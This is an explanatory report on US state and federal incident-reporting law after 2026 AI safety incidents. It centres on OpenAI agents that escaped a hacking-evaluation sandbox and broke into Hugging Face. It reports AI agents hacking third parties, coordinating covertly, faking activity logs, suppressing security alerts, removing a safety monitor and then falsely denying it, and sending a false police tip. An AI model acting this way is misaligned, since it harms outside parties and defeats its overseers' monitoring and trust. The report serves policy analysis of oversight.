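# Government oversight of AI companies after a safety incident: who investigates and what must be reported

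## What is an AI safety incident, and what happened in 2026?

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, acts outside the limits its developer set, or comes close enough to either to warrant investigation. The legal definition varies by jurisdiction. California requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report a "critical safety incident", while the European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and defines it differently. An event in July prompted most of the 2026 debate. Without being told to, agents belonging to OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

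### Agents, sandboxes and loss of control

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take actions over many steps. Developers usually train and test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment intended to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation, while restricting which code it can run and whether it can affect anything outside. The isolation was incomplete by design, because agents could fetch software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could reach the internet.

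An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. When testing hacking skill, the developer switches off safeguards that the public version carries, to measure the most the model can do. In ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July events, agents must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, but the agents rarely gave up on them. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

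Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer did not intend or could not stop at once. The term covers anything from an agent that avoids a fee on a public website to one that takes over a server, and it does not imply malice. OpenAI attributes the July conduct mainly to agents looking for test answers. Whether an action counts as loss of control also depends on what the model was told to do. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an April test of Mythos, an Anthropic model then at an early stage, in which a researcher told it to escape from a sealed-off computer and get a message to him or her. Mythos did so, then exceeded the assignment by building itself a route to the wider internet.

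The law does not treat all such events alike. When an agent harms an outside party, the victim has its own grievance, and older laws on hacking and data breaches may apply, though they fit badly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, told KQED that the July break-in would likely have been a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a foreign state had carried it out on purpose. It is harder to say whether it is a crime when no person intended it.

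If an escape from a test environment hurts nobody, people outside the company may never notice it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that on 20 September an OpenAI agent left its sandbox during a training run and reached an external chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

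Deception of the developer raises a different problem, because it spoils the evidence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI report of 20 October on agents that tried to deceive staff and took steps to weaken the company's monitoring while doing internal coding tasks. An investigator who later asks for the monitoring records would be relying on the system the agents interfered with.

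Theft of model weights is a separate matter. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. A person can steal weights without any AI misbehaving. None of the incidents described below is a reported theft of weights.

An event can also change category as people learn more about it. OpenAI first handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security problem. MeriTalk reported in *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* that the company only later concluded its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The category can affect who must receive a report, since the recipients tend to differ between rules on cyber incidents and rules on AI models.

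### The Hugging Face incident, step by step

Most of what the public knows about the weeks before the intrusion comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company's engineers found that agents left the first stray file in the package service on 20 April, and that one agent first left a note for others on 12 May. These notes grew into a message board where agents in supposedly separate runs exchanged requests and discoveries.

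OpenAI's staff are first known to have noticed something irregular around May 26, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The people who would lead the response in July did not realize how significant this was. Nothing in OpenAI's account of May suggests that anyone outside the company heard of it.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), counted this among several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

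The package service then collapsed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level access to the service. They took it offline and rebuilt it. On 6 July the company sent a bug report about the flaw the agents had used to JFrog, which makes the software. JFrog is the first outside party named in OpenAI's report as having been in contact with the company about these events. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and had a new message board.

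Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion that followed, which noze summarised in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut the intruder's network access. IBTimes UK reports a total of about 17,600 recovered actions and roughly two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face itself. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July; the agents spent the earlier days getting into position through other services. About 700 agents took part, according to the lawsuit that Bonta filed in November, which IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

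The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store material related to their test. They found login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the tests. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and weighed that against the goal of solving the task.

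During these days, Hugging Face discovered that it had an intruder but did not know whose it was. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, but OpenAI did not know that an intrusion was under way.

The public learned of the attack on 16 July from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had detected and contained it on its own, hired forensic specialists and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but not which model powered the system. Law enforcement therefore heard from the victim before the developer knew it had anything to report. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

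OpenAI's own discovery began with an alert on 19 July about unusual use of internal credentials. Less than three hours later, agents were reading 956 secrets stored in the company's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert, but had not yet seen a connection to Hugging Face. They found one on 20 July, when Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its clean-up and had found an OpenAI server's address in its own investigation of the same event.

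OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended and about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the internet. It is less clear what the company told governments. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had informed law enforcement and other government authorities, but *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks*, the NDTV Profit article that relayed the statement, does not name any agency. The White House was monitoring the incident on 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). The FBI declined to comment for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). On KQED's reading, California's AI law did not require a report.

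On 28 July, after the admission, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners of those services. The fullest accounts came out on 26 August. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) describes a 37-page report from the company and a 91-page analysis by two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the late-May observation and the June alert. The August publications give only OpenAI's account of those two events.

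### The other disclosures of 2026

Other cases soon followed, and the Hugging Face incident looked less like a freak event. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) include many of them. Where the announcement is the only evidence of when an event happened, the table gives the latest possible date.

| What happened | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Who brought it to light | Reported by |
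|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased OpenAI model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-hosting site | By 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI | KQED |
| Anthropic's models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left connected to the internet | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Lau and colleagues |
| Meta's models hacked real systems during pre-release testing | By 26 August | Between late July and 26 August | Meta | Axios |
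| An Anthropic model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, the company's fourth such case | By early September | Early September | Anthropic | Lau and colleagues |
| Google's models broke into or probed outside systems | By September | September | Google | Lau and colleagues |
| OpenAI's models affected dozens of third parties, US and Australian government websites among them | June for Australian sites; otherwise by 25 September | 25 September; a further Australian site on 2 October | OpenAI, in a review of past activity | MeriTalk, IBTimes UK, Lau and colleagues |
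| Anthropic's agents tried to apply for visas on a State Department site, sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip and evaded a fee on a Georgia state site | By 9 October | 9 October; Georgia named on 26 October | Anthropic | Lau and colleagues |
| OpenAI's agents tried to deceive staff and weaken monitoring | By 20 October | 20 October | OpenAI | Lau and colleagues |

The developer disclosed the incident in every row except the one involving Hugging Face, a victim with the skill to catch the intruder and the willingness to publish. In the other cases, outsiders depend on whether the developer looked and how much it chooses to tell. OpenAI said that it would generally withhold the names of the organisations it notified where they needed protection, but the press named the Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission as affected.

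Bonta's lawsuit suggests that such a list can leave out many cases. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 cases by the time he sued on 16 November. As IBTimes UK points out, the larger number counts cases that the company itself reported to the state, not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may well be right, and if so, other developers' public lists may be incomplete too.

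### Reporting, investigating and ordering a change

Public discussion of "oversight" after July often ran together three legal powers that work quite differently.

A duty to report requires a developer to notify a particular body of a defined kind of event within a set time, without being asked. California's law, for instance, gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Such a duty depends on the developer noticing the event and classifying it correctly. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw the agents' activity and judged that the run could continue, so a deadline that starts when a developer discovers a reportable incident would probably not have started that day.

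A power to investigate lets an official demand documents or testimony whether or not the developer thinks there is anything to report. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that 15 states were demanding transparency from the company. Three weeks later, the Attorney General of Alabama, which had belonged to the coalition, announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A court can enforce a subpoena, unlike the coalition's request. Bonta's office served one in October, the month before it put the figure of 80 into a complaint. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, also sent subpoenas that month, to OpenAI and Anthropic.

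A power to order changes lets an official make a developer stop a test, rebuild a sandbox or hold back a model. An official who can subpoena a company's records does not necessarily have this power. Bonta has had to ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), and the judge may refuse. In the meantime, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, locked away the weights of the model chiefly responsible and, on 25 September, paused training of its most capable models. It took these steps voluntarily and can reverse them unless a court or a regulator with the necessary power orders otherwise.

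## What must developers report under US state AI laws?

Three states have enacted laws requiring frontier developers to report certain AI incidents to the government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, so it already applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted its own in July 2026. All three laws define a reportable incident the same way, so California officials' interpretation of the definition this summer may well influence the other two states.

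### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the reporting duty on frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company can exceed the threshold by improving a model it already has. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

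SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers. A small company that trains a very large model would therefore face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report an incident.

According to Lau and colleagues, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body or where federal law pre-empts it, and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would pre-empt it.

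### The four kinds of incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of these descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

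A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

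The definition excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Property damage includes damage to intangible property, so the loss of stolen code or data could count, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

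These rules treat injury and financial loss differently. If an agent escaped its developer's control, shut down a hospital's computers and caused one patient's death, the developer would have to report the incident to the state. If escaped agents took $900 million from bank accounts and injured nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the agents had also deceived the developer in the way described above.

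### What a report contains and who reads it

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

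The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more. The report does not have to include logs or explain the cause, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand either. Because the developer must make the legal case that its own conduct produced a critical safety incident, a company in doubt has some reason to decide that it did not.

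Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A victim such as Hugging Face could have filed a report without waiting for the developer. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

A separate requirement covers risks that arise before a model's release. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. In principle, the state could learn from these summaries that agents inside a company had started to get around its controls. But the act does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a test such as ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation behind the July events, counts. The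 summaries also cover only risks that the developer has chosen to assess.

The public does not see incident reports or reports on internal use, because SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law. Inside Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read reports on internal use. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security, but neither has to tell the victim. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed.

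Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it. The same maximum applies to a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its published safety framework.

### Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

SB 53's descriptions of incidents involving model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and no account of the July intrusion mentions either. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but that alone does not make the incident reportable under SB 53.

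On the natural reading, the catastrophic-risk description does not cover the intrusion, because the reported harm was too small. A risk of mass casualties or of $1 billion in losses materialises when the casualties or losses occur, and no published account of the intrusion suggests losses anywhere near $1 billion. The agents' conduct does match two of the listed kinds, since they carried out a cyberattack that no human was directing and evaded their developer's control. Someone could argue that any harm from such conduct should count, but then the numbers in the definition would have no effect.

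The remaining description, deception, is the only one that requires no harm. METR, one of the two research organisations that OpenAI gave access, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique, but whether it qualifies legally could depend on why the agents did it, because the deception must serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The case would be weaker if an agent falsified a record only to score better on the test.

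The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, because it is narrower than press reports suggest. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. But the exception appears only in the law's deception test, so a developer whose agent killed someone during a hacking evaluation would still have to report it. The exception also covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and ExploitGym elicits hacking. The exception would fit an evaluation in which researchers give a model the chance to disable its own monitor to find out whether it will.

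It is harder to say whether the July deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not say what the increase should be measured against. Hundreds of agents joined an attack on a company that nobody had told them to attack, and the same skills could do far more damage if used against a hospital or a power grid. However, the agents were looking for test answers and took little else.

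State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. This conclusion is easy to defend for the parts of the definition that depend on harm. But the agency judged the part on deception early, since METR's analysis came out 16 days after the hearing. Mission Local's account does not explain how Cal OES applied that part. The agency defended the law's narrow scope in a later statement and did not announce a different conclusion.

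OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so if the intrusion had qualified, the company would have had until 4 August to tell Cal OES. That deadline fell two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

### Agents that weakened OpenAI's own monitoring

OpenAI's disclosure of 20 October is a clearer test of the deception rule, because the agents involved were doing ordinary coding work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, a Reuters story, describes two incidents. On 3 October an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts because it interpreted an earlier instruction not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, as covering safety notifications too. On 6 October an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code.

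CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reported that the Astra agent then told the human programmer it had not done this. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off.

The company did not rate either October incident among its most severe. It said both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. It had no satisfying explanation for this, and said it was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

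The evaluation exception doesn't apply here, because nobody designed these tasks to test whether an agent would deceive its developer. The Sol agent probably still falls outside the rule because, although it weakened OpenAI's monitoring, the published accounts describe a misread instruction and mention no lie.

The Astra agent lied after it had removed the monitor. A false denial can keep a monitor switched off for longer, which subverts monitoring just as surely as removing it does. OpenAI could argue that the agent only misdescribed what it had already done, and so used no deception to subvert anything, but that distinction seems too fine.

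Whether there was a catastrophic risk is less clear. An agent that drops a monitor to make its code match a template does not appear to be planning an attack. But OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, its highest category, meaning that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. Losing monitoring on such a model matters more than losing it on a weak one. A reasonable official could decide either way, and other developers would benefit from knowing which view Cal OES favors.

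Nobody outside the company and the state appears to know whether OpenAI reported the incidents. The Reuters and AFP stories mention no report to Cal OES, and neither does The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC story. According to ABC, OpenAI discovered the Astra incident on 6 October. If it was reportable, the deadline was 21 October, a day after the company published its account. If OpenAI discovered the Sol incident on the day it happened, any required report on it was due by 18 October. Publishing an account on a website does not satisfy the duty to notify Cal OES. Any report OpenAI filed is confidential, and the yearly summary will not name the company.

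### The argument over the threshold

SB 53 originally defined a critical safety incident more broadly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a staff analysis from September 2025, lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They limited certain categories of incident to events that result in harm. The earlier wording might have covered a model's escape that injured nobody. Legislators also dropped requirements for independent audits starting in 2030 and for publishing risk assessments for internal use, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

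Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill after these changes, while Anthropic supported it. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed OpenAI among the opponents, who wanted Congress to set a national policy instead.

There is a sensible case for a high reporting threshold. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". AI companies suffer phishing, stolen passwords and ordinary break-ins like any other business, and a state emergency office gains little from hearing about all of them. If a vague duty led companies to report everything for fear of a fine, officials could miss a serious incident. Investigating and writing up minor incidents also takes time that engineers could spend fixing them.

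That burden would depend partly on the number of reports. If the figure in the California Attorney General's lawsuit is right, a rule that covered every loss of control would have produced more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone. A state agency could probably read 80 short reports, but it would need a way to sort them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the triage of incident information among the choices California must make early. It also says the state will need to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES.

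Critics say the state learns of incidents too late. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objected that three of the four kinds of incident require injury or death to have occurred already. That slightly overstates the point, since catastrophic property loss would also qualify, but the threshold for property loss is so high that this makes little practical difference. One of SB 53's legislative findings is that timely reports let the government respond when models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". An agency cannot do that very well if it learns of such capabilities only after someone has died. The July intrusion was the kind of warning that the finding describes, but under Cal OES's reading the company did not have to report it.

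Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly committee that approved SB 53 by 10 votes to none and later held the August hearing. At the hearing, she said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If Cal OES receives no reports, the statute gives it no way to tell whether there were no qualifying incidents, developers failed to notice them, or developers chose not to file.

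Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that helped sponsor SB 53. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, could have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. Calvin also pointed out that outside researchers had not examined OpenAI's organisational failures, and that it was still unclear what the company knew and when. A lower reporting threshold would only partly address this, because a four-item report on an incident need not cover the weeks of missed warnings before it.

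Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong, although the work was not finished. He regrets the veto of its predecessor, SB 1047, and told Mission Local in September that it would have covered the intrusion because it gave the state several ways to act. Wiener is running for Congress on this record. His claim about SB 1047 is plausible but unproven, because the quoted remarks do not identify which provision would have applied.

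Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but this is only partly true of the reporting rules. Each year from 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES has no general power to rewrite that definition by regulation, so the Legislature would have to change it.

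In August, OpenAI asked the California Legislature to amend SB 53, which it called an important foundation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal security.

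The first proposal closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion and is a notable concession from a company that opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53. But in the passage Engadget quotes, the company proposes a duty to monitor, not a duty to report. A developer could find a serious incident while monitoring its agents and still have no obligation to tell Cal OES, unless the amendment also changed the definition.

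The wording of the reporting rules appears unchanged so far. The codified section on Counsel Stack, a legal database, matches the 2025 act. California enacted another AI bill, SB 813, in 2026, but it adds a separate chapter to the Government Code, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer largely decides what the framework says, but it must cover certain subjects, including how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer's framework also promises to report lesser incidents to the state, the developer could face a penalty for not reporting them, even though they fall outside the act's definition of a critical safety incident.

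The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has broken its own rules at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) set out the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the accompanying documents assigned a tier in any category.

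OpenAI told the reporters that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under a different internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it said remained the foundation of its approach. In its view, the governance framework explains how those practices meet legal requirements. That may be an adequate answer for cyber offence, where the company published an assessment, but it is a weaker one for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. No court has ruled on the complaint. If all three allegations succeeded, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

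The Midas Project could make this case because both the promise and the model documents are public. Outsiders cannot check incident reporting in the same way, because the reports and any decisions not to file them are not made public.

### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, as an amendment that replaced the 2025 text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the amendment brought the law closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, contains California's four descriptions of incidents nearly word for word, including the exception for evaluations that elicit deception. The deadlines appear in the New York State Senate's *Section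 1422 Reporting* (2026).

Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely tracks the other two laws' definitions and thresholds but adds an independent audit that neither requires. The table's Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, and from law firms' summaries of the enacted law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms the reporting deadline, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* covers enforcement.

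| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
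| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers only | The Attorney General and the emergency agency enforce the law; private parties cannot sue under it |
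| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028, for large frontier developers |
| Date in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and publish frameworks and undergo audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Source | California Legislature | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly, Morrison Foerster, McDermott |

The shorter deadlines would not have changed the outcome in July. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so if an intrusion falls outside that definition, the developer does not have to report it in any of the three states, whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

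For an event that does qualify, when the reporting period starts could matter as much as how long it lasts. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, and a company can dispute when that was. New York and Illinois count from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Under the latter rule, a developer whose engineers had the relevant facts would find it harder to argue that the period had not started because nobody had yet drawn the conclusion. The difference matters in practice because OpenAI's staff missed warnings before July.

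New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. New York's statement must name the company's owners and three contacts. Developers there also pay the running costs of the office that enforces the law. That office can make rules, which may let it clarify vague phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk". In California, Cal OES can issue regulations only to recognise an equivalent federal reporting regime. A developer that then chose to report federally could stop reporting to California, but in New York it would have to send the state office a copy of each federal report.

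The Illinois audit comes closest to addressing Bauer-Kahan's doubt about whether anyone complies. A large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest and let the auditor see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and describes any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary with a redacted copy of the report, and to send that copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General.

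In the version of the bill before signature, however, the audit covers only the section on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would examine whether a company follows its own procedures for identifying critical safety incidents, but would not have to check whether it reported the incidents it found to the state.

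## Does any US federal law require a report?

No federal statute requires a developer to report that it has lost control of an AI model. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues reported. A developer may still have to report an incident to the federal government if the incident falls under a law that Congress or an agency wrote for another purpose, such as protecting power grids, investors or military data. Most of these laws require the organisation that suffers a break-in to report it. When an AI agent breaks into another company, that company may therefore have to tell the government while the developer does not.

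### General laws that an incident could trigger

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, the critical-infrastructure law (not yet in force) | Companies in 16 sectors, with many small businesses exempt | A substantial cyber incident at the company, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident has occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
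| Federal agency reporting | Federal civilian agencies | A cyber incident at the agency | One hour | CISA |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies | A cyber incident on the company's systems that it judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The SEC and the public |
| Risk disclosure before a share offering | A company about to sell shares to the public | The offering | Before the sale | The SEC and the public |
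| State breach-notification laws | The business that owns the personal data | Someone acquires certain personal data without authorisation | Varies; 30 days in California | The people affected and often the state attorney general |
| Defence contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 | Contractors that have accepted the clause | A cyber incident affecting protected defence information, the systems that hold it, or operationally critical support | 72 hours after discovery | The Defense Department |

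The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is the broadest of these. Congress passed it in 2022 and told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the rule implementing it. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024. The statute gave it 18 months from then to finish, but it missed that deadline and a later target of September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

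CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Industry asked for lighter burdens and clearer definitions, so the final rule may cover fewer. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents to CISA, as Mascellino (2026) found in November in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* make reporting voluntary for everyone else, but the agency asks all organisations to report incidents and explains how in *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting*.

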